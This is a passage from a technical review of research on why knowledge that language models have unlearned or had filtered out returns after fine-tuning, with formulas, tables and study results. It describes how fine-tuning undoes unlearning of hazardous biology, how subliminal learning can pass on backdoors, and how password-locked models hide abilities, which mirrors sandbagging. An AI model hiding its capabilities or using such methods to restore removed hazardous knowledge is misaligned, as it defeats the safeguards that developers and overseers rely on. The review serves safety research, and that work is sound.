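- The expected improvement per association is (n₂/n²) E‖x‖² E‖v‖², where x is an input vector.
- If n₁ and n₂ stay fixed fractions of n, the probability of improvement approaches 1 as n grows, as long as the lengths of the input vectors do not vary too widely.
- Learning n₂ new associations of the same kind brings no more expected improvement than relearning the n₂ old ones.

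The last theorem is consistent with the keyboard experiment, in which a comparable control condition produced less recovery. The third theorem gives a useful guarantee even for fairly small networks. In a network with 100 weights and normally distributed inputs, relearning 50 of 100 associations has at least a 90% probability of helping the other 50.

Dividing the expected improvement by the expected squared error before relearning, which is E‖x‖² E‖v‖²/n per association, shows that relearning removes a share n₂/n of the error. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of the error on the rest in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000 weights. In the two-weight example, the share is one half, which is also the average of cos²θ over all angles.

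In a large language model, this share would be tiny. If each of a million training tokens counted as a separate association in a model with 8 billion weights, training on them would remove about 0.01% of the error on anything else. The RMU model regained 92% of its lost biology accuracy after training on mathematics, so its case must have been very different.

One difference is that real inputs have a lot in common. Hinton and Plaut explain that random input vectors with an average activity of zero are nearly perpendicular in large networks, so the transfer from one retrained association to another shrinks as the network grows. The transfer does not shrink if activities lie between 0 and 1, because the angle between the vectors stays well below 90°. Two long random strings of zeros and ones, for instance, stay about 60° apart as their length increases. When inputs share a direction, repairing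 the weights along that direction can help many associations at once.

### When forgetting makes relearning harmful

In their 2008 paper, Stone and Jupp changed only the way the network forgets. Instead of drifting at random, every weight shrinks toward zero by the same fraction λ. In the two-weight example, each output also shrinks by that fraction, so the error on A depends only on A's target and the error on B only on B's. Because the targets are independent, the middle term in the formula is zero. If the targets have variance s², relearning B raises the expected squared error on A from λ²s² to

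$$\lambda^2 s^2(1+\cos^2\theta)$$

At 60°, the error grows by a quarter, exactly as much as it fell with random drift.

Suppose A's target is 1 and every weight has shrunk by half, so the output for A is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. If B's target is also 1, relearning B moves A's output to 0.75 and lowers the error to 0.0625. If B's target is −1, relearning B moves A's output to 0.25 and raises the error to 0.5625. The average error across the two cases is 0.3125, which is higher than before relearning.

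Stone and Jupp prove that, under similar conditions, relearning some associations increases the expected error on the others for any number of weights, except in trivial cases. The network must still be able to store all the associations at once, and the inputs and targets of the associations it does not relearn must have no preferred direction and be independent of the rest. Under mild further conditions, the probability of harm approaches 1 in large networks. Their simulations used 100 weights and 100 associations. According to the formula they compare with those simulations, relearning half of the associations roughly doubles the expected error on the others.

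The shrunken weights still contain all the information, since doubling them would undo the halving and restore every association. Yet relearning some of the associations moves the network further from the rest. So when fine-tuning fails to bring knowledge back, it may be because it changes the weights in the wrong way.

### Tangent kernels and shared entities

Modern networks are not linear, but a small enough change to the weights has a nearly linear effect on the output. Let f(x) be a model's output for input x, and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to the weights. The tangent kernel is

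$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The kernel K measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In the two-weight network, the gradient is the input vector, so K is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The kernel in Huang and colleagues' equation for refusals has a similar role.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (October 2026) uses tangent kernels to study knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a row of numbers for each entity and kind of relation. In one such model, TransE, the row for Paris plus the row for "capital of" should be close to the row for France. A fact's score depends only on its own three rows, so it is easy to see which facts can affect each other.

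An unlearning method makes the model forget a fact about Paris by moving the row for Paris, which also makes the model worse at true facts about the city that it was supposed to keep. When a user later trains the model on some of those true facts, the row moves back, and the forgotten fact can return. The study's experiments trace most of the return to the rows for entities, although facts also share rows for relations.

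The study approximates the change that further training makes to the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\Phi^{\top}(K+\rho I)^{-1}r$$

The rows of Φ are the gradients for the new training facts, and K is their tangent kernel, ΦΦᵀ. Each entry of r measures how much unlearning worsened the score of one training fact. The constant ρ shrinks as training gets longer. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of the forgotten fact predicts how much that fact's score will change. With a single training fact, a gradient of length 1 and ρ = 0, the predicted change is −e_B cos θ, as in the two-weight example.

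A simplified version of the theory predicts that a share ρ/(κ + ρ) of the unlearning survives in a direction where K has eigenvalue κ. With ρ = 0.1, about 9% survives if κ is 1 and about 91% if κ is 0.01. If the training facts do not depend on a direction, training cannot reverse the change in that direction. Unlearning should therefore last longer if it changes the model in directions that later training rarely affects.

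Facts in a graph can often be inferred from one another, so even the reference model may rank the forgotten facts higher after the same further training. The study measured recovery by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking. The table shows how much more each method's score rose than the reference model's for TransE on FB15k-237, a graph of 14,541 entities. The last column gives this excess as a percentage of the gap between the original and reference models before the further training.

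| Unlearning method | Excess rise | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.044 | 76.1% |
| ZeroFisher | 0.074 | 129.0% |
| KAU | 0.022 | 37.5% |

These figures come from the worst of 48 training configurations for each method, not the average. GraphDPO and ZeroFisher are existing methods, while KAU is the study's own. KAU predicts the effect of further training and makes each fact stay forgotten after that predicted change. In a separate comparison at similar levels of forgetting, removing the prediction from KAU raised the excess from 0.0111 to 0.0250. This is good evidence that the theory explains an important part of how the facts return, since a poor prediction would be unlikely to prevent so much of their return.

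The theory doesn't capture everything, since facts still return after KAU. The formula also assumes that gradients stay fixed during training and that the optimizer is ordinary gradient descent, but the real training used Adam, which rescales each weight's updates. The researchers trust the formula to rank facts by how much they will recover, but not to predict the size of the recovery. In a language model, a gradient can involve nearly every weight, so nobody can identify the connections between facts in the same way.

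### Training that hides facts and then restores them

Another study from October 2026 shows old facts returning without any deliberate unlearning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on biographies of two groups of invented people. They randomly split the possible answers, such as cities, into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

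The model's recall of the first group collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned them, its recall of the first group partly returned, although the training never repeated any of that group's biographies. Recall then declined again, but slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily, without the collapse and return.

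Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a simple two-layer network. The input for fact i is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a direction that all the facts share and eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact. The overlap between any two inputs is therefore about α, which plays the role of cos θ. Early in fine-tuning, every new fact pushes the model toward the same half of the answers. Because the inputs overlap, this push also moves the internal representations of all the old facts in nearly the same direction. The model then favors answers from the wrong half for the first group, though it can still mostly tell which answer within the right half belongs to which person.

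The return depends on normalization, an operation in the network that rescales each representation to a fixed length. A large common shift therefore leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. Write s for the size of the shift and u for the size of the specific part. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\,\frac{u\,(u\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+u^2)^{3/2}}$$

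where d is the number of dimensions of the representation. The margins γ_sh and γ_ind measure how much the shared and specific parts favor the right answers to the new facts. At first the specific parts point to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, γ_ind is positive and the shift gets in the way, so training shrinks it again. Without normalization, the old facts collapsed and never came back.

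The researchers also tested this explanation in the language model. When they removed the average change in the answer scores of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This is strong evidence that a common shift had hidden the facts.

A pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, behaved similarly when Palit and colleagues fine-tuned it on facts about invented people with random employers, cities and languages. Its recall of facts it already knew rose slightly, collapsed, and then recovered. The initial rise resembles template repair, because training on factual documents made the model more likely to give an answer at all. When the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts did not recover. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training does not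 reverse it.

Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. So even the facts that further training never restored were mostly still in the weights. The contrast between people and products is less certain, because the two datasets differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

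### Where the linear picture fails for unlearning

Stone and Jupp's theorems assume that forgetting does not depend on the associations. Deliberate unlearning breaks this assumption, because it computes the change in the weights from the forget set. In the two-weight example, gradient ascent on A moves the weights along a. If the method also keeps B exactly right, it can move them only at right angles to b. The formula for relearning B then gives these results, with c as the error on A after unlearning:

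| What changed the weights | Squared error on A before | After relearning B | Change at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | σ² | σ² sin²θ | 25% less |
| Decay toward zero | λ²s² | λ²s²(1 + cos²θ) | 25% more |
| Gradient ascent on A | c² | c² sin⁴θ | 44% less |
| Gradient ascent on A, with B kept right | c² | c² | none |

Recovery of A is largest after gradient ascent on A alone, and it is certain as long as the inputs are not perpendicular. Gradient ascent damages B in the same way as A, so repairing B reverses part of the damage to A. *When Forgotten Facts Return* found the same process in knowledge graphs.

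If unlearning has preserved performance on the retain set, however, a linear network should regain nothing from further training on that set. This fits the finding in *Beyond Forgetting* that training on Wikipedia text did not undo RMU. It fits Siddiqui and colleagues' results less well, since fine-tuning their image classifiers on the retain set alone restored recognition of nearly all the forgotten airplanes. Small errors on thousands of retain images might add up to a large change in the weights, but it seems at least as likely that the linear approximation breaks down.

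Stone and Jupp's formula also predicts little recovery from random drift in a network with far more weights than training examples. Recovery was indeed small after Siddiqui and colleagues' noise-based method, which approximates random drift. The large recoveries after SCRUB and similar methods therefore depend on something more specific than the spread of information over many weights.

RMU is even further from the linear case. Its large vector for forget-set text resembles the common shift in Palit and colleagues' network. Normalization would shrink the specific part of each representation, and Łucki and colleagues restored RMU's biology score by removing one direction at each layer. A small change to a shared block like this could restore hundreds of answers together, whereas in a linear network recovery is proportional to the change in the weights. A linear model also can't describe a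 training path that curves toward sensitive weights, which is how Springer and colleagues explain lost refusals.

The common shift would still not explain why training on mathematics problems undoes RMU. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, training reversed the shift because the shift interfered with the new facts. RMU leaves activations on ordinary text almost unchanged, so its vector should interfere little with arithmetic. Comparing a model's prediction loss on GSM8K before and after unlearning would show whether unlearning caused any damage that the mathematics training could repair. If it caused none, the biology knowledge must have returned as a side effect of learning something new.

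## What happens when nothing was left in the weights to release?

Fine-tuning on harmless text doesn't seem to give a model dangerous knowledge it never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on a dataset with hazardous biology removed, then fine-tuned them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Models that had learned the biology and then gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on the material to be forgotten, quickly lost their protection under the same fine-tuning.

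One would expect this if the articles released the biology in the second case. If the articles had taught it, the filtered models should have improved too. The comparison covers only circuit breaking, though, not RMU or NPO. O'Brien and colleagues also used the same settings as in their deliberate attacks, which ran for up to 10,000 steps. That is much more training than the few samples of Wikipedia text that failed to undo RMU in *Beyond Forgetting*.

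### Taking the biology out of the training data

The filter uses a list of 6,178 terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods, that a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP forget set. The strong version drops every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In the weak version, a small classifier rechecks the flagged documents in the final stage and removes only 4.96% of them.

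In a test on scientific papers, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but about four in ten of the papers it flagged were harmless. The filtered models may therefore have been trained on a little of the hazardous material, and their training data certainly left out a lot of ordinary biology.

All the models have 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Besides the full set of WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other, the model never sees the choices together. The researchers compute how probable it finds each answer by itself, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. These are the accuracies in percent, where guessing gives 25:

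| Model | All questions | Harder questions | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The researchers tested the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, using the WMDP forget set, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Earlier defenses added after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could train for longer.

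Reteaching therefore looks very different from release in these models. Fine-tuning on text about the missing subject teaches it slowly, and fine-tuning on other text doesn't teach it at all.

Other work from 2026 supports the claim that filtering can remove a chosen ability and leave others alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford also found that filtering individual tokens, rather than whole documents, works better at larger scale.

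Filtering pretraining data does much less to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one pretrained without toxic and harmful text. After instruction training, the filtered model withstood fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the other, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for a general tendency such as trying to comply. This seems plausible, because a model can learn to comply from almost any text in which somebody answers a question. A filtered model is therefore a poor control for studying lost refusals, although it is a good one for unlearned facts.

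### Can a filtered model work out what is missing?

A model may be able to answer a question about something it has never read by working out the answer from related knowledge. For example, a filter that removes papers about dangerous viruses will leave some textbook material about ordinary ones. The objection applies to unlearning too, since a model that seems to have recovered an answer might have inferred it instead.

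The filtered models seem to have some ability of this kind. They scored 34% or 35% on the harder questions when they could compare the choices, but close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately. Apparently they could rule out some wrong answers without recognizing the right one.

Guessing strategies can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on the full WMDP biology test. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, which is more than either filtered model scored. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, got 54.7% without seeing the questions.

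This affects how to read the results for the Llama models that were trained on school mathematics after unlearning. The GradDiff and NPO models ended up no better than Llama 3.3 did without the questions, so they may have regained few of the forgotten facts. The RMU model's 69.5% is much harder to explain this way. (Llama 3.3 may have used some hazardous biology to judge the choices, so 54.7% isn't a clean estimate of what guessing alone can do.)

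Practice with the test format made little difference. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, which they had screened with the same list of terms. Accuracy on the harder biology questions rose by 2.1 points in the unfiltered model and 2.0 in the filtered one. Since the gains were nearly equal, there is no sign that the practice released hidden knowledge.

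The researchers also had another language model rewrite the WMDP forget set so that its facts were wrong, and they mixed the result into the last stage of pretraining. They hoped that a model trained on false facts would be even harder to teach than one that merely lacked the correct ones. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Training on false statements shouldn't teach a model true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the test. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting. Either way, training on text about the tested subject can raise a model's score even when the model has very little knowledge to release.

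Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make the objection more exact in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. If a developer leaves a harmful dataset out of training, the weights contain no information about which examples were in it, but they can still contain a great deal that is useful for the harmful task, because safe data may teach the same skills.

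Their experiment tested how quickly versions of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, learned to tell world news from business news. A model that had learned the task and then unlearned it needed about 252 training steps to learn it again. A copy with the same pretraining that had never trained on the task needed only 75, and a network with random weights hadn't learned it after 1,000. General knowledge of English was evidently enough for the second model to learn quickly. That model was much worse than the unlearned one at the other news categories, so the two were not well matched, but the result shows that a model can learn a task quickly without having an old memory of it to release.

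Sorting news is a skill, however, and a single fact can be much harder to infer. A model cannot work out an invented person's birthday from general knowledge. The effect of a mutation on a virus falls in between, because it may follow from principles the model knows. The filtered models also did well on a biology test when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering had not removed their ability to understand the subject.

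It is uncertain how much a more capable model could infer. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full biology test, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their filter removed a lot of harmless biology that might have helped. A stronger model with a more precise filter might infer more of the missing knowledge. The WikiText result does show that, in models of this size, ordinary text doesn't prompt enough inference to change the score.

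### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Pretraining a model again with filtered data is expensive, and somebody has to find the data to leave out. Distillation is a possible shortcut. It trains one network, the student, to give the same output probabilities as another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to rebuild unlearned models in new weights. (This is not the group that proposed the unlearning depth score.)

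The researchers first tested what happens when a network that already has an ability is trained to copy one that never learned it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on only English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They trained a third model in the same way, starting from random weights.

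Finally, they trained all three on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, while the student that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as its teacher. The same pattern appeared when models that were supposed to know only addition and subtraction were trained on multiplication and division. So the formerly bilingual model still had something useful for Korean in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it.

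This can happen in a network with only two weights. Rosati and colleagues consider one that multiplies its input x by weights a and b, so its output is abx. Suppose b holds something the network has learned and a determines whether it reaches the output. If a is 0, the output is always 0, whether b is 1 or 0. If this network is a student that learns only from the outputs of a teacher that always outputs 0, it gets no signal to change b, because its outputs already match the teacher's.

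Now train each version to output x, where x is either 1 or −1. The squared-error loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

If a is 0 and b is 1, the derivative with respect to a is −1 and the derivative with respect to b is 0. One step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the network's output is then correct. If both weights are 0, the network starts with the same output, but both derivatives are 0, so gradient descent changes neither weight. A newly initialized student of a teacher that has no Korean ability has no old weight like b, and nothing in the teacher's outputs would train it to form one.

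A developer won't normally have a perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used models that had unlearned Korean or multiplication and division by ordinary methods, including gradient difference, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the forget set. Training a randomly initialized network to imitate each unlearned model made relearning much slower, and in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

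The result is worse when the teacher has unlearned poorly, because the student can learn whatever remains in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to retain, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher's student was less robust than the MaxEnt teacher's, but still more robust than the model trained with RMU alone.

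Training a student from nothing is slow, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Write θ for the unlearned weights and N for random numbers like those that a new network starts with. The damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network restarts from random weights. The student then trains on the undamaged model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues call the method UNDO.

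They measure robustness by where the model ends up between unlearning alone and filtering:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where P is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. If relearning brought the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered one to 20% and the UNDO model to 50%, for instance, R would be 0.5.

More damage gave more robustness but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, damage helped little until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The size of the noise, β, mattered much less than α.

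The results on dangerous knowledge are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning the WMDP material, and relearning became slower for both biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. The researchers think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

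There is also less reason to believe that UNDO removed the knowledge in this case. The settings, α = 0.25 and β = 0, shrink every weight by a quarter and add no noise. Multiplying the weights by 4/3 would restore them exactly, much as in Stone and Jupp's networks with decaying weights. The shrinking therefore removes no information, and any removal has to come from the short training afterwards. A fresh student gives much stronger reason to believe the knowledge was removed, because it never contains the old weights.

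### Removal or a stronger barrier?

Unlike distillation into a fresh network, ILU keeps the old weights. Wang and colleagues took the idea for its penalty from invariant risk minimization, a method for learning an internal representation that lets the same final predictor do as well as possible in several settings. They treat a later fine-tuning task as one of these settings, and try both unrelated data and the forget set itself as the data for that task.

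Writing out the penalty shows how little it has to do with the forgotten facts. Suppose that w multiplies the scores z that the model gives to possible next tokens. Let y be the actual next token and p the model's probabilities. The derivative of the prediction loss at w = 1 is then

$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

ILU's penalty is zero when, averaged over the mathematics problems it normally uses, the actual token's score equals the average score expected from the model's own probabilities. At that point, making the model more or less confident across the board would not initially reduce its loss on those problems. A model can meet this condition while keeping all its knowledge of biology, so any removal has to come from the ordinary unlearning loss. The penalty makes the result harder to undo by fine-tuning.

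The August 2026 experiments suggest that some knowledge remained behind this barrier, since the model trained with RMU and ILU regained more than half of its lost accuracy, although some of that gain may be a recovered ability to guess. ILU's better results in Wang and colleagues' own tests are evidence that the barrier can hold under some kinds of training, but not that the knowledge was gone.

Slow relearning also can't show whether anything was left in the weights, even when the training data contain the missing subject. Rosati and colleagues retested O'Brien and colleagues' models by training them on most of the WMDP biology questions and testing them on 100 others. The unfiltered model scored 60.0% on the test questions, and the strongly filtered one scored 45.3%. The researchers then made changes to the weights that took little compute and did not change the models' outputs. One change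 raised the filtered model's score after training to 54.0%, and another lowered the unfiltered model's to 42.7%.

The unfiltered model had lost none of its knowledge, yet it now looked at least as hard to retrain as a model that had never had it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection once one allows for such changes, which goes further than their evidence supports. They ran only three seeds with a simple optimizer for 293 steps, and on 100 questions a difference of six points could easily be chance. They also trained on the benchmark's own questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about the 10,000 steps on scientific papers and no evidence about the result on WikiText. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat resistance to one training procedure as proof that a model lacks the knowledge.

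A better test would compare how much an unlearned model and a matched reference model improve on facts that neither sees during the new training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using their models to study unlearning, and these models make the test possible for real biology. A researcher could unlearn the hazardous biology from the unfiltered model, with or without ILU, and then give it and a filtered model the same training. Both could train on mathematics, or on some of the forgotten facts if the test uses other, independent facts, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments. If the unlearned model improved more, it must have kept some of the knowledge. If it didn't, the researcher would need to try other training settings, including changes to the weights like those in the retest, before concluding that nothing was left. Even then, another procedure might recover the knowledge.

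## Does the cost of restoration follow the information supplied?

The cost of restoration often doesn't follow the information supplied. A model can regain hundreds of unlearned facts from text that contains none of them. Yet a model that never properly learned a subject can need twenty times the usual amount of text to learn it. Part of the confusion is that "cost" covers several quantities that don't rise and fall together.

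### Five measures of cost

Researchers measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a behavior by training steps, distinct examples, computation, the distance the weights move, or the bits of relevant information in the new data. A toy model shows how the amount can be large by one measure and small by another. It stores the answers to eight yes-or-no questions as eight weights, each +1 for yes or −1 for no. A ninth weight, c, is the score for "I don't know" and starts at 0. The model gives a stored answer only if the absolute value of that answer's weight is greater than c.

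In version A, unlearning raises c to 10 and leaves the answers unchanged. In version B, it sets all eight answers to 0 and leaves c unchanged. Both versions then reply "I don't know" to everything. Suppose training moves each wrong weight by 0.1 per step. Restoring version A requires one answered question, on any subject, because the model only has to learn to answer, while restoring version B requires all eight answers.

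| Cost of full restoration | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 10 |
| Distinct examples | 1 | 8 |
| Computation (steps × examples per step) | 100 | 80 |
| Distance moved | 10 | 2.8 |
| Bits about the eight answers | 0 | 8 |

By steps or distance, A looks much more thoroughly unlearned, although it has lost nothing and B has lost everything.

Studies of real models disagree in similar ways. Siddiqui and colleagues found that recovery tended to be smaller when unlearning had moved the weights further, but Chen and colleagues conclude that distance alone is a poor guide, because it matters which weights moved. The amount of computation is no more reliable a guide. Yoon and colleagues restored unlearned facts faster with LoRA than by training every weight, even though LoRA uses far fewer resources. Guo and colleagues found the reverse for refusals, which LoRA damaged much less than full fine-tuning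 did.

How hard it is to restore a behavior also depends on the method of attack. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut Yi-6B's score on the forget set from 78.90 to 0. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the prompt and rounding the weights to four bits failed to restore any of the score, but further training raised it to 78.21.

A low score after unlearning also does not mean that the removed behavior will be hard to restore. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied standard fine-tuning to several unlearned models, and the older unlearning methods lost most of their effect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that the methods with the best scores before a relearning attack allowed the most recovery after it. This is partly unavoidable, since a model can only regain what it has forgotten.

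Step counts are more informative with a baseline. *UnAct* (2026) retrained image classifiers on a class they had unlearned, using five images of that class per step mixed with images of other classes. After five steps, a model unlearned with the study's own method recognized 87.3% of the images in that class, and a model unlearned with an older method recognized 33.6%. A reference model originally trained without the class still recognized none. However, using only one image per step damaged the reference model too much for the researchers to draw any conclusion.

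Earlier learning doesn't always speed up relearning so much. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) measured how many steps it took to make the right answer 90% probable. For facts the model had never seen, the median was just under four. Having learned a fact before saved about 0.69 of a step, or 18%, though according to the study this percentage depends on the training settings. So a fact may still have left something in the weights even if relearning it takes almost as long as learning a new one.

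### Three accounts of restoration

One account is reteaching, in which the new data rebuild content that the model lacks. Another is a shared suppressor, which hides all the facts and can be turned off by a few bits of evidence. The third is graded access, in which the facts are still in the model, but training has suppressed some of them more strongly, or more separately, than others.

A simple formula covers all three. Let kᵢ be the strength with which the model stores fact i, s the strength of a suppressor that acts on every fact, and uᵢ the strength of one that acts only on fact i. The model states the fact if

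$$k_i > s + u_i$$

If kᵢ is 0, only reteaching can help. If the facts are intact but every uᵢ is 0, there is a shared switch. Graded access covers cases where the uᵢ differ.

Suppose a model stores 100 facts, each with a strength of 1, and s is 5. For 60 of the facts uᵢ is 0.5, and for the other 40 it is 2. The model states none of them. If training on unrelated text gradually lowers s to 0, the score stays at 0% for a long time, and then 60 facts return at once. The other 40 stay hidden however long this training continues, so the score levels off at 60% even though all 100 facts are still in the weights. The number of steps depends on s and the level of the plateau depends on the uᵢ, but neither depends on how much information the new text contains about the facts.

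The accounts make different predictions. "Held-out facts" here are forgotten facts that don't appear in the retraining data.

| | Reteaching | Shared switch | Graded access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the cost | How much content is missing | The strength of one suppressor, hardly the number of facts | How strongly and how separately training suppressed each fact |
| Unrelated data | Never work | Work if they weaken the suppressor | Restore the facts that have little suppression of their own |
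| Held-out facts | Stay lost | Return with the rest | Return in part |
| Partial plateaus | At the share of facts in the new data | Only if the model is damaged | Common |
| Reference model | Learns as much from the same data | Doesn't gain the facts | Doesn't gain the facts |

A reference model can therefore distinguish reteaching from the other two accounts, but not those two from each other. Telling them apart requires held-out facts or plateaus.

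Unlearned models can regain knowledge that the fine-tuning data does not contain. RMU models regained biology knowledge after fine-tuning on arithmetic, and Deeb and Roger's models regained dates that were held out of the fine-tuning data. Reteaching therefore does not explain restoration in unlearned models generally. It does fit O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data, which learned hazardous biology from papers on the subject but not from Wikipedia.

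Even when a model lacks content, the amount missing doesn't determine how much training is needed to restore it. *DETER* compares models with a billion weights whose ordinary pretraining data contained no medical text. For some of them, the researchers also interleaved pretraining with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, these models needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as the models with filtering alone. The suppressed models had no more to learn than the others, and their weights might even contain some trace of the medical text, since gradient ascent uses that text. They resemble version A of the toy model, which takes more steps to restore than the version that has lost everything.

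### Could unrelated data contain the answers?

Reteaching could still explain the returned facts if apparently unrelated data contained them in some hidden form. There is some precedent for this in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. In one example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes expressed a fondness for them too, for instance by beginning an answer with "Purrfect!"

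The effect extends beyond tastes. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have used it to pass on backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off) and the ability to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. A person therefore can't be sure that a dataset is irrelevant just by reading it.

Researchers disagree about when this happens. Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must share their starting weights, because only then will the odd patterns in the numbers correspond to the same bias in the student. It notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, pretraining data, size and architecture,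 and reports that teacher and student need not share any of them. In some models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carried much of the preference, and shuffling does not change those frequencies.

The effect doesn't depend on LoRA either, according to the same study. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports a variant of the effect with full fine-tuning, using a teacher whose activations the researchers had shifted directly.

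None of this makes reteaching a plausible explanation for the main results on biology. Subliminal learning requires a teacher model that has the trait. People wrote the GSM8K problems, so no model that knew the hazardous biology could have left traces of it there. The same is true of WikiText and the film reviews that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used.

The assumption is less safe for data that a language model wrote, such as Alpaca. It would be least safe if the original model had written the fine-tuning data for its unlearned version, since the two share nearly all their weights. In terms of the information bound, the data might then reveal an answer only when combined with those weights.

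A reference model whose starting weights differ from the unlearned model's might fail to pick up a hidden signal in model-written data that the unlearned model can use, and the researcher would then mistake reteaching for release. The two models should therefore have the same starting weights, as they do in TOFU, unless the data are human-written.

### Skills behind a password

The best evidence that a shared switch can exist comes from models that researchers built to have one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning reveals a model's hidden abilities. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password could confirm that the ability was still there.

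They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to prompts without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved exercise can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have already been in the weights.

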